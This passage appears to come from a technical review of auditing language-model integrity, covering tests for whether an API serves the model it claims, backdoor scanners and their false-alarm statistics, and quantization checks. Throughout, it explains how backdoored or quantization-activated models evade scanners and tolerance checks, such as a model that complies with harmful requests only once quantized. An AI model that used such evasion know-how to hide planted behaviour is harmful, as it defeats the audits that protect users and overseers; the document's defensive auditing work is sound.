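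Two million random edits would mostly damage a model, but an attacker could use the same free space for edits chosen to produce a particular result. Liu and Tsai showed that a small set of targeted changes, each too small for the check to count, could alter the model's answer to a chosen prompt. The method worked on two of three test prompts, and on one the model gave "hot" as the opposite of "hot". It changed single answers and didn't install a backdoor with a trigger, but it showed that a model can pass the tolerance check and still give an answer that an attacker selected. Liu and Tsai conclude that a verifier should repeat the declared quantization and compare hashes exactly wherever possible.

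Some checks tolerate changes so that they can identify altered copies of a model. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) computes short codes for image classifiers and measures what share of the bits differ after fine-tuning, pruning or distillation. The method is meant partly to catch pirated models. A thief may fine-tune a stolen model to disguise it, so the owner wants the altered copy to match. A match is evidence that two models have a common origin, but it can't show that nobody has tampered with the copy.

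### Testing which model an API serves

Customers who use a model through an API see only its answers and can't inspect its weights. A provider could save money by serving a quantized copy or a smaller model under the same name. Statistical tests can check for such a substitution by comparing the API's answers with those from a trusted copy.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this up as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples could come from the same distribution. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a given prompt it is

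MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted model, z and z′ are two answers from the API, E is the average over such pairs, and k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should agree as often as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

In a simple example, each answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no". If the trusted model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the API does so 77% of the time, two answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 when both come from the trusted model, 0.646 when both come from the API, and 0.716 when one comes from each. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.646 − 2 × 0.716, or about 0.034. To find out whether a value this large could arise by chance, the test repeatedly draws both samples from the trusted model and records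 the MMD each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test flagged a typical model altered by quantization or text watermarking 77.4% of the time (its median power). It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit model from the 32-bit original. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test flagged Llama-3 8B more than half the time after the model had made a single pass over a small set of programming examples (42 training steps at a low learning rate), even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Harmless training on one subject can therefore make a model fail a test on another.

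In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider), and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published Llama weights. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, because they considered serving the model at 16 bits acceptable. They decided what counted as the same model before applying the statistics, and a stricter customer could have chosen the 32-bit version alone as the reference.

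The flags did not closely match what providers had disclosed. Together.ai had said that it used quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, which did not see the results before publication.) Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The answers from Perplexity's version varied less than the reference model's. Quantization could cause that, but so could a different sampling setting with the original weights.

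Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the API only once, so that a provider can't recognise an audit by its repeated questions. The auditor also collects 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted local copy. Each answer gets a score based on how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its tokens were. The auditor then computes

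r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U · number of ties) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the API's answer scores higher than 83 of the local ones and ties with none, r is 0.83. When both models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the values from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The test flags the API if they aren't, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

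Because a dishonest provider might send only some requests to the cheaper model, Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. A test that ignored the answers and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Quantized model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
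| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

On the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, the rank-based test did no better than raising alarms at random. The number of samples limits what such tests can detect. An auditor who knows a token's original probability needs about 50 samples for an 80% chance of detecting a move from 90% to 77%, and about 20,000 for a move from 50% to 51%. Combining evidence from many tokens helps these tests, but 100 answers of at most 30 tokens each are still few when the shifts are small.

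The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning within the first pass over 500 examples, whether they were ordinary instructions or answers to harmful questions. An auditor therefore can't tell from the alarm which of the two the provider used.

A more recent test needs very little text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, companies that pass a customer's requests on to other companies' models. They ask five simple multiple-choice questions, such as a request to pick a random number from a list, 50 times each. Models have stable preferences in such choices. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the relay's answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two sources were the same. The method combines the five p-values with

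T = (1/5) · Σ tan(π · (½ − pⱼ)),

and converts T back into a single p-value. If four questions show nothing (p = 0.5) and the fifth has p = 0.001, the combined value is 0.005, so a changed preference on one question is enough to flag the relay.

The method clearly told almost all of 16 current models apart, including models from the same family. For the four models in the cost analysis, it reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But Miao and colleagues did not test quantized copies of the same model, so their results don't show that the problem with 8-bit models is solved.

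### A correct alarm for one person and a false one for another

A customer who paid for the full-precision model wants to know if the provider has quantized it, so an alarm about quantization is correct, but an auditor looking for tampering would count the same alarm as false. When the test fails to flag an 8-bit model, it has missed the change the customer wanted to detect, but for the auditor it has correctly passed a harmless model.

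The table applies this to several causes, assuming that the auditor reads an alarm as a sign of an attack.

| What the provider did | Outcome | For the customer | For the tampering auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly quantized to 4 bits | Flag | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Secretly quantized to 8 bits | Pass | Miss | Correct pass |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data without saying so | Flag | Correct alarm | False alarm |
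| Added a harmless system prompt | Flag | Depends on the contract | False alarm |
| Served a backdoored copy, with no trigger among the test prompts | Pass | Miss | Miss |
| Ran the same weights on other hardware | Flag | False alarm | False alarm |

The backdoor row is the most serious for the auditor. A backdoored model can answer ordinary prompts almost exactly as the original does, as Tanveer's altered Phi-2 did, and a few hundred samples can't reveal a difference that small. These tests can therefore flag harmless compression and miss the attack the auditor is looking for.

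System prompts, the hidden instructions a provider puts before the user's text, cause many of the flags raised when the model hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues kept the promised model and changed only its instructions or settings. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, in lower case or in a particular data format led to a flag in 99–100% of audits. Giving GPT-6-Sol a neutral persona or a long, irrelevant context led to a flag every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to small changes, which led to a flag in at most 31% of audits. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't determine whether a mismatch comes from another model, added tools or a different configuration.

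### Mismatches without any change to the model

The same weights, prompt and settings can produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A language model adds up thousands of products at every layer, in an order that depends on the type of graphics processor, the kernel (the small program that carries out the calculation) and often how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch.

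These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a method for checking that a server ran the right computation, states that if rounding changes each token's final score by at most ε, the K highest-scoring tokens stay the same as long as the lowest of them leads the next token by more than 2ε. In the worst case, one score falls by ε and the other rises by ε. With a smaller lead, rounding alone can change which tokens are in the top K. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may diverge completely. Comparing two answers word for word is therefore unreliable, even when the model always picks the top token.

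Statistical tests can also raise false alarms, though they should be less sensitive to hardware differences because they compare distributions. Zhu and colleagues compared three models across two types of NVIDIA processor, keeping each model's weights the same. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the rank-based test flagged 5.8–9.4% of the comparisons and the MMD test flagged 8.4–14.2%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the highest ones. Part of the excess could come from the tests' approximations rather than the hardware. A team running such a test daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year at a 5% rate and about 52 at 14.2%.

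Formatting differences can raise the rate of failed checks far more than rounding does. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's API, the MMD test flagged it in every trial. The test compares answers position by position, and the API was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Before that fix, the rank-based test had flagged the same API in only 19% of trials, because it scores how likely the tokens are instead of comparing characters by position.

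If the provider cooperates, a verifier can check the computation more directly than by sampling answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites two such methods. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes, so small rounding differences need not cause a mismatch. LOGIC checks the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. Both methods must tolerate some numerical difference, so, like semi-fragile watermarks, they may miss tampering that stays within the tolerance. *TensorCommitments* tests this weakness by searching for alterations that barely change the numbers it checks but change the meaning of the answer.

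Other researchers try to eliminate rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Liu and Tsai cite work that makes a model's calculations identical on every run, and work that replays them bit for bit as evidence for an audit. If an exact replay doesn't match, rounding can't be the cause, so the weights, the input or the software must have differed. But these methods check only how a provider ran a file, so they can't rule out a backdoor that was already in the approved copy.

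## How far can a reported false-alarm rate be trusted?

A detector with a published false-alarm rate of zero may have a true rate of one in five, because researchers often test detectors on fewer than twenty clean models. Even a well-measured rate can mislead an auditor who uses a threshold set on too few models or who scans a collection in which backdoors are rare.

### Zero false alarms in a small test

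*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches a language model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and generates text under 510 decoding settings. It then collects text fragments that recur in the output and cuts them into short candidate strings.

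To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A trigger should make the output more predictable and unlike the model's usual answer, and the model should give it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. The scanner then runs a final test of the ten best candidates on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

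The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. To see what the second result is worth, suppose the true false-alarm rate is p and the clean models are independent. The chance of no flags in n models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 13 models, the test is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 20.6% at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that.

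The scanner came close to a false alarm on one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, which gave very similar answers to the test questions when given the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Fine-tuning could produce more such phrases. The scanner first extracts memorised training text, so if a model was fine-tuned on support documents, many candidate phrases would probably come from those documents. If a ticket heading makes the model give a standard reply, its answers become more alike and the score rises. A model that gives the standard reply to everything would be less likely to cause a false alarm, because the scanner subtracts the similarity between answers given without the candidate phrase.

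The tests on 13 clean models don't show how often this happens. Microsoft says in its announcement that it tested open models "in their clean form". Bullwinkel and colleagues mention LoRA and QLoRA only for the backdoored models, and don't describe any of the clean ones as quantized or specially fine-tuned. Their results suggest that training a backdoor into a quantized model needn't make the scanner miss it. On the two base models where they tried every training method, the scanner found 11 of 12 backdoors trained with QLoRA and 11 of 12 trained without it.

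The zero also covers only one of the scanner's two tests, because the published scores for clean models all come from the fixed-output test. The other test looks for backdoors that insert security flaws into code. It flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs, measured on 20 prompts. If a clean model wrote insecure code for two of the 20 prompts, any one of the ten candidates could trigger a flag by raising that number to five.

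Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested harmless fine-tuning more directly by running the released scanner on eight clean fine-tuned models. The highest score was 0.38, so none would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. With only eight models, however, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 31%. Pooling them with the original 13 models lowers that limit to 13%.

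A low false-alarm rate is less impressive when the same scanner misses many backdoors. The scanner also scored none of their 18 poisoned models above 0.24. Those models have no trigger phrase to find, because the planted content is set off by a kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner wasn't designed for such attacks, but it also missed two of four models that did have a trigger phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise found only one related text among 512 generated by a model with their Harry Potter backdoor.

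The table applies the same confidence level to several results.

| Test | Clean models flagged | 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Microsoft's scanner, run by Sun and colleagues | 0 of 8 | 31% |
| Microsoft's scanner, run by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for each base model | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
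| Bulut | 7 of 320 | 4.07% |

Bulut's result, with seven false alarms, is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than zero false alarms on 50 models. The limits all assume that the tested models are independent and resemble the ones an auditor will scan. If several share a base model or training data, the real uncertainty is larger.

### Thresholds set at the highest clean score

A common way to set a threshold is to score a few clean models and use the highest score. None of those models can then cause a false alarm, so their false-alarm rate of zero can't be used to predict whether the next clean model will cause one.

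The chance that the next one does cause a false alarm depends only on the number of reference models, m, if all the clean models are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Put the m reference models and the new clean model in one list. Ignoring ties, each of the m + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold with probability

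1 / (m + 1).

The expected false-alarm rate is 20% with Lelle's four clean 7B adapters and 50% with the single clean model behind Khilar's threshold for Qwen. An auditor needs 19 reference models to bring it down to 5%, and 99 to reach 1%.

These probabilities are averages over all the reference sets an auditor could draw, so the false-alarm rate for a particular threshold can be much higher. It exceeds q only if all m reference scores fall in the lower 1 − q of the clean distribution, which has probability (1 − q)ᵐ. With four reference models, there is a 41% chance that the rate is above 20% and a 6% chance that it is above 50%. With one reference model, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An auditor needs 59 reference models to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

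The calculation uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. If backdoored models score ten times as high as clean ones, an auditor can raise the threshold well above the clean maximum with little loss in detection. This works for most of Khilar's backdoors but not for Lelle's 7B adapters, because their clean and poisoned scores overlap.

Exchangeability fails when the new model comes from a different training recipe, because knowing the recipe then helps predict which model will score highest. For example, all three of Lelle's clean rank-32 adapters scored above all four clean rank-16 ones. If all seven were exchangeable, the rank-32 adapters would have only a 1 in 35 (2.9%) chance of taking the top three places. Setting a separate threshold for each rank restores exchangeability only with respect to rank, not other training settings.

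A reported false-alarm rate can also fail to hold when the recipe stays the same. If researchers try many statistics and keep the one that best separates their clean models from their poisoned ones, they favour a statistic on which those particular clean models happen to score low. New clean models weren't used to choose the statistic, so they will tend to score higher.

Some thresholds seem to transfer to new settings. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for models that process both images and text. Its accuracy changed only marginally when the threshold came from a different base model or a different attack. The proposed explanation is that the method separates the scores of clean and backdoored models so widely that the exact threshold hardly matters. But accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so the false-alarm rate could have changed more than the accuracy did. Switching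 base models also doesn't test the effect of compressing one.

### How many flags are correct

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Let π be the share of scanned models that contain a backdoor, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If one model in a thousand is backdoored, 100,000 models include 100 backdoored ones. At Bulut's rates of 85% detection and 2.2% false alarms, the detector flags 85 of those and about 2,198 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 85 of the 2,283 flags, or 3.7%, are correct.

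In Bulut's test, 85% of the flags were correct, because about one model in eight was backdoored. The next table shows how the percentage of correct flags changes with the share of backdoored models. The last column uses Bulut's upper limit for the false-alarm rate.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Flags correct at 2.2% false alarms | Flags correct at 4.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 70% |
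| 1 in 100 | 28% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 0.21% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative rather than measured. The right figure depends on where the models come from, and it should be higher for a file from an unknown uploader than for a well-known company's release.

Even when only one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor about 37-fold, and a pass lowers it to about one in 6,500. But a team that deleted every flagged model would delete about 26 clean ones for each backdoored one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.085%. Confirming a rate that low would take some 3,500 clean models with no flags, far more than any study in the first table used.

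Harmless transformations can cause most of a detector's false alarms, even when few models have been transformed. Suppose a tenth of the clean models are 4-bit copies, and the detector flags half of those (a hypothetical rate) but only 2.2% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate rises to 7%, and the quantized copies account for 72% of the false alarms. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, only 1.2% of flags are then correct, so the detector is hard to use even though it fails on only one kind of model.

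The detection rate in the formula may not carry over either. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested trigger searches and detectors trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Backdoors planted with more aggressive or more conservative training than usual were significantly harder to find. If Bulut's detection rate fell to 40% for such backdoors, and one model in a thousand were backdoored, the share of correct flags would drop from 3.7% to 1.8% with no change in the false-alarm rate.

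### When "suspicious" counts as a flag

Some scanners give more than two verdicts, so their false-alarm rate depends on which verdicts count as a flag. Tanveer's scanner rates a model as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It rates a model as backdoored only if the model responds to a candidate token by generating something like a request to run a program or download a file. Weaker evidence, such as unusual activations on a rare token, leads to a rating of suspicious.

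| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If only a "backdoored" verdict counts as a flag, the scanner's detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 0%, with an upper limit of 16%. A team using this rule would have to accept models rated "suspicious", which include every clean model and one backdoored model. If "suspicious" also counts as a flag, both rates are 100%, and the scanner is no help because it flags every model.

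Tanveer acknowledges that this creates a "benign-review burden". Each scan takes 7 to 146 seconds, so scanning a thousand models would take at most about 40 hours of computing. If a person had to review all thousand at two hours each, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The reviewer would also start with little evidence, because this kind of anomaly is common in clean models, where rare and special tokens often produce activations unlike those of ordinary text.

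Bulut's detector would take less work to follow up. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, about one in 27 flags is correct, which means about 54 hours of review for each backdoor found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed backdoor could do. A bank checking one model before release can easily review a single false alarm, but a platform that hosts millions of models can't review 2% of them by hand.

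Even Tanveer's count of zero false alarms is weaker evidence than the 16% limit suggests, because the rule was developed partly on the same 22 models. Earlier versions raised false alarms on a harmless tutorial about a text encoding and on strings produced by clean GPT-2 and Llama models. Tanveer removed the part of the rule that caused them, so a low count on the same collection was to be expected. Some of the backdoored files are differently packaged versions of the same model. The only backdoored file that received just a "suspicious" verdict was connected with llama.cpp's GGUF format. Tanveer did not isolate the cause, so this is at most a hint that conversion can hide a backdoor from the scanner.

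### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal calibration uses the ranking argument behind 1/(m + 1) to set a threshold with a proven limit on false alarms. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) applied it in *CBD* to a backdoor detector for image classifiers, which they present as the first certified backdoor detector. "Certified" means they also prove that the detector catches attacks whose triggers are small and keep working when noise is added to the image.

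They add random noise to copies of one image from each class and record, for each image, the share of copies that the classifier assigns to each class. They average these shares over the images, and the largest average is the score. In a clean model with four classes, each class should receive about a quarter of the copies, so the score is near 0.25. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class, so noisy copies of other images fall into it and the score rises.

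To learn what clean scores look like, the auditor trains N clean "shadow" models on a small trusted dataset. The p-value of a suspect model is

(number of shadow models that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

and the detector flags the model if this is at most α, usually 0.05. With 100 shadow models, a suspect is flagged when no more than five score as high as it does. With ten, even one is too many, so the rule becomes the highest-score threshold again. The expected false-alarm rate for an exchangeable clean model is then 1/11, or 9%, even though α is 5%. The proven limit approaches α only as N grows. With 100 shadow models, the auditor can be 95% confident of a rate below about 10%.

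The proof requires only that the shadow models be independent draws from one distribution and that the clean models under inspection tend to score no higher than the shadow models, not full exchangeability. Xiang and colleagues expect the second condition to hold because shadow models learn from less data and sometimes get unusually high scores. They found the expected pattern on all four of their datasets. Average scores also barely differed between 20 clean models they trained on balanced data (0.445) and 20 they trained with one class over-represented (0.429).

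High-scoring shadow models make the detector miss backdoors, so Xiang and colleagues let users discard the highest-scoring share β. The limit on the false-alarm rate then approaches α + (1 − α)β, which is 24% instead of 5% when α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. In their tests, discarding a fifth of the scores raised average detection from 77% to 89%. The false-alarm rate stayed at zero for traffic signs and house numbers but rose from zero to 25% for CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of the clean models on each of the three datasets.

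The guarantee fails if a harmless transformation raises clean models' scores above those of the shadow models. Heavy compression might do this by damaging a classifier so that it assigns noisy images to a single class, which would then dominate the average just as a backdoor's target would. The main experiments did not include compressed models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

If the score distribution of clean transformed models is at total variation distance d from that of the reference models, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most d. This bound is of little use when d is close to 1, as it seems to be for Lelle's rank-16 and rank-32 adapters, whose scores don't overlap. Estimating d also requires scores from clean transformed models, which an auditor could instead use to set the threshold directly.

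Two later approaches deal with the problem differently, but neither extends Xiang and colleagues' guarantee to a transformed model. Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly forgo conformal prediction and formal guarantees so that their scanner can work on many models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold by running 50 clean prompts through the model under test, with a target of 5% false alarms. A transformed model gets a new threshold, so only the prompts have to be comparable. Tests with 50 further prompts on clean models also gave low false-alarm rates, but both the target and the measured rates are shares of harmless prompts, not of clean models.

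### What a paper must report

For a published false-alarm rate to apply to a quantized, pruned, distilled or fine-tuned model, the paper should give:

- The number of clean models that went through that transformation and the number flagged, with an upper confidence limit. With no flags at all, it takes 59 models to support a rate below 5% and 299 to support one below 1%.
- The settings of the transformation, such as bit width, method and group size for quantization, or learning rate, number of steps and adapter rank for fine-tuning.
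- Results for the same clean models before and after, so that readers can separate the effect of the transformation from false alarms that were already there.
- The number of base models, datasets and random seeds behind the clean models. Three hundred quantized copies of one model say little about other models.
- The source of the threshold, including how many clean models set it, whether they went through the same transformation, and whether any of them also appear in the test or helped to choose the statistic.
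- How much the detector searched. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, their own detector flagged none of three clean models when it examined three tasks per model, and one of the three when it examined ten. Testing many classes at once has a similar effect in Neural Cleanse.
- A count of every verdict, including "suspicious" results and scans that failed to finish.
- The detection rate on backdoored models that went through the same transformation, at the same threshold, since a detector that has stopped working raises no false alarms either.

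## How should an audit control for harmless transformations?

Few published false-alarm rates meet these conditions, so auditors usually have to measure a detector's response to a transformation themselves. They can do this by applying the same transformation to a model they trust and scanning the result. If the detector also flags the transformed trusted model, its flag on the suspect model is not evidence of tampering.

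A clean model for comparison can help a great deal. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model wrote code to analyse the weights of backdoored fine-tunes. It flagged 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone, but picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when it received each one with a clean fine-tune. Choosing between two models is easier, but guessing would have got only about half the pairs right.

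### Record the parent, the transformation and its settings

A label such as "4-bit" isn't enough to identify a quantized model. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), reproducing one requires the original checkpoint, the quantization method, the group size, the calibration data, the precision of weights and activations, the excluded layers, the kernels, the software version and the hardware. An audit needs similar records for other transformations.

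| Transformation | Settings to record | Can an auditor repeat it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Method, bits for each matrix, group size, calibration file, software release, compiler settings, processor | Usually, with all the settings |
| Pruning without retraining | Share removed, how the software chose the weights, whether it zeroed or deleted them | Yes |
| Merging an adapter | Adapter file, scaling factor, number format | Yes, with the same software |
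| Fine-tuning | Data and its order, learning rate, steps, batch size, adapter rank, trained layers, precision, seed | Rarely |
| Distillation | Teacher, starting weights, prompts, loss function, training settings | Rarely |

The record should identify the parent model by its hash, because a name can refer to several versions. The OLMo 2 model described earlier had its real parent on a separate branch, and subtracting the wrong parent's weights still gave a plausible update. The record should also give the order of the steps, because fine-tuning all the weights after pruning removes most of the zeros.

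Auditors should ask for this record before they scan. A supplier who already knows which statistic looked odd could choose settings that explain it.

### Repeat the deterministic steps

Quantization, pruning without retraining and merging an adapter are usually deterministic, so an auditor who has the parent model and all the settings can rerun them and compare hashes. A match shows that nobody otherwise edited the weights between the parent and the delivered file, and the comparison needs no threshold.

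Reproducing a file works reliably on one machine with one build of the software. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of platform, build and format ten times each, and each combination produced the same file all ten times. Reproducing somebody else's file is harder. They took four popular repositories, each with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, and tried to recreate the files from the details in the model descriptions, but only one of the eight matched.

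Part of the problem was that in three of the four models labeled "4-bit", the publisher had kept some matrices at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8. The delivered file's header lists each matrix's format, so an auditor can copy the formats from there. With those formats and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five on ARM. The remaining file came from an older software release, and none of the six builds Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it.

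The auditor also needs the calibration file itself, because the text used to create it is not enough. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text with the stated release. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (its weight matrices and other stored arrays). A random seed is also needed if the method picks calibration text at random or rounds at random, but not for plain rounding.

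A match is much stronger evidence than a mismatch. If any plausible build reproduces the file, the auditor can stop, because a tampered file would not match by accident. A mismatch may still be due to an unrecorded compiler or processor. An auditor who has the full-precision parent can avoid the comparison by discarding the delivered file and quantizing the parent with trusted software. The software must be trustworthy because some attacks alter the quantization tool itself. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) excludes such attacks from its defence.

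Repeating the quantization can't reveal a backdoor in the parent model, because even an untampered quantization will usually preserve it. It also can't show that the supplier chose the calibration file in good faith.

### Train clean copies where exact repetition is impossible

Fine-tuning rarely gives identical weights twice, even with the same seed, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time. The auditor therefore trains several clean copies from the same parent and uses their detector scores to set the threshold. The copies should match the suspect model in learning rate, number of steps, batch size, adapter rank, trained layers and precision. A mismatch in learning rate or adapter rank alone can cause false alarms, as in the earlier examples.

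According to Khilar, the method's z-scores require at least five clean models plus a separate reference, but five are too few for a reliable threshold. If the threshold is set at the highest score among m clean models, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/(m + 1), which is 17% for five models and 5% for 19. Khilar also found that the highest scores of two clean models at the same layer could differ by a factor of two to three, so a single clean model is a poor guide to normal variation.

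If the auditor trains the copies on the supplier's data and somebody has poisoned it, the copies will learn the same backdoor and the suspect model will look normal. The auditor should therefore train the main set of copies on data of the same kind and amount that the auditor has screened.

A few extra copies trained on the supplier's data can then help explain a flag. If they show the same anomaly, it comes from the data, and the auditor should inspect the relevant documents. If they don't, the declared training doesn't explain it. A control can't reveal a fault it shares with the suspect model, such as a backdoor in their common base model.

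If the supplier provides only a quantized file, the auditor should quantize the clean copies with the same settings. This makes the comparison fair but less sensitive because, as noted earlier, any weight that training has pushed across a rounding boundary then differs by a whole step. If the weights of two fine-tunes differ by d before rounding and the step size is s, the typical difference after rounding is

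√(s · average |d|).

Quantizing to 4 bits in groups of 128 weights turns a difference of 1.4% of the weights' typical size into one of about 6.7%. Auditors should therefore ask for the full-precision fine-tune even if the company will run only the 4-bit copy.

### Scan at full precision and again in the deployed form

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization, because Neural Cleanse no longer found their backdoors at 8 bits. An audit that only did this would miss backdoors that stay inactive until somebody compresses the model. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a backdoor doesn't respond to its trigger at full precision. A trigger search on the full-precision model would therefore not find it.

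A full-precision scan is better for ordinary backdoors, but finding dormant ones requires scanning the quantized model, even though the detector may work less well on it. Pandey and Ye's recommendations cover both scans, because they also advise testing the exact configuration that will be deployed.

Ordinary accuracy tests of the quantized model are not enough to rule out a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested six combinations of attack and bit width on CIFAR-10 classifiers. After quantization without a defence, the models put 97–100% of images with the trigger in the attacker's class but still classified 81–92% of normal images correctly.

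Some dormant backdoors in language models are easier to notice because quantization alone activates them, without a trigger phrase. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, report a compromised 3-billion-parameter model that complied with none of the harmful test requests at full precision but with 82% of them after quantization. Asking both versions the same questions would expose such a change if the questions cover the affected behaviour.

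Auditors can also make a copy of the model, convert its quantized weights back to 32-bit numbers, and run a trigger search on it. The copy keeps the rounding of the weights but lets the search compute gradients, which Li and colleagues describe as difficult in quantized models. It doesn't reproduce any rounding of activations, so auditors still have to test the deployed model.

Activation comparisons need a quantized control as well, because quantization shifts the activations of every model. For each layer, Seo and colleagues measured the average relative shift,

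D = average of ‖h_quantized − h_full‖ / ‖h_full‖,

and subtracted the value for a clean model quantized in the same way:

excess shift = D_suspect − D_clean.

In the representative cases Seo and colleagues examined, compromised models had a positive excess. They used this measure to study the backdoors and did not set a detection threshold or measure false alarms. They also assume that a real defender has no clean version of the model. But an auditor who has trained clean copies could quantize them and check whether the suspect model's shift falls within the range of shifts in the copies.

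Auditors can also apply a protective method to every quantized model without first deciding whether it is compromised. Li and colleagues' method reduced the success rate of all six CIFAR-10 attacks to below 3%. Seo and colleagues add a correction, calculated from 50 ordinary prompts, that restores part of the full-precision computation. It reduced one attack's success rate from 68% to 0.3%, and they report that it didn't make clean models less useful. The full correction raised average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB. A smaller version raised memory use by only about 3%, but left that attack with a 6.9% success rate.

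These methods address only backdoors that quantization activates. If a backdoor already works at full precision, restoring the full-precision computation will preserve it. A corrected model's hash will also differ from that of the standard quantized file, so the team has to record the correction as another transformation.

### Compare the change with its purpose

Before reading the results, the auditor should write down what the fine-tuning was meant to change and what it must leave alone. Bulut's brief required the model to get better at writing code for web requests and prohibited any other change, especially to where those requests go, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

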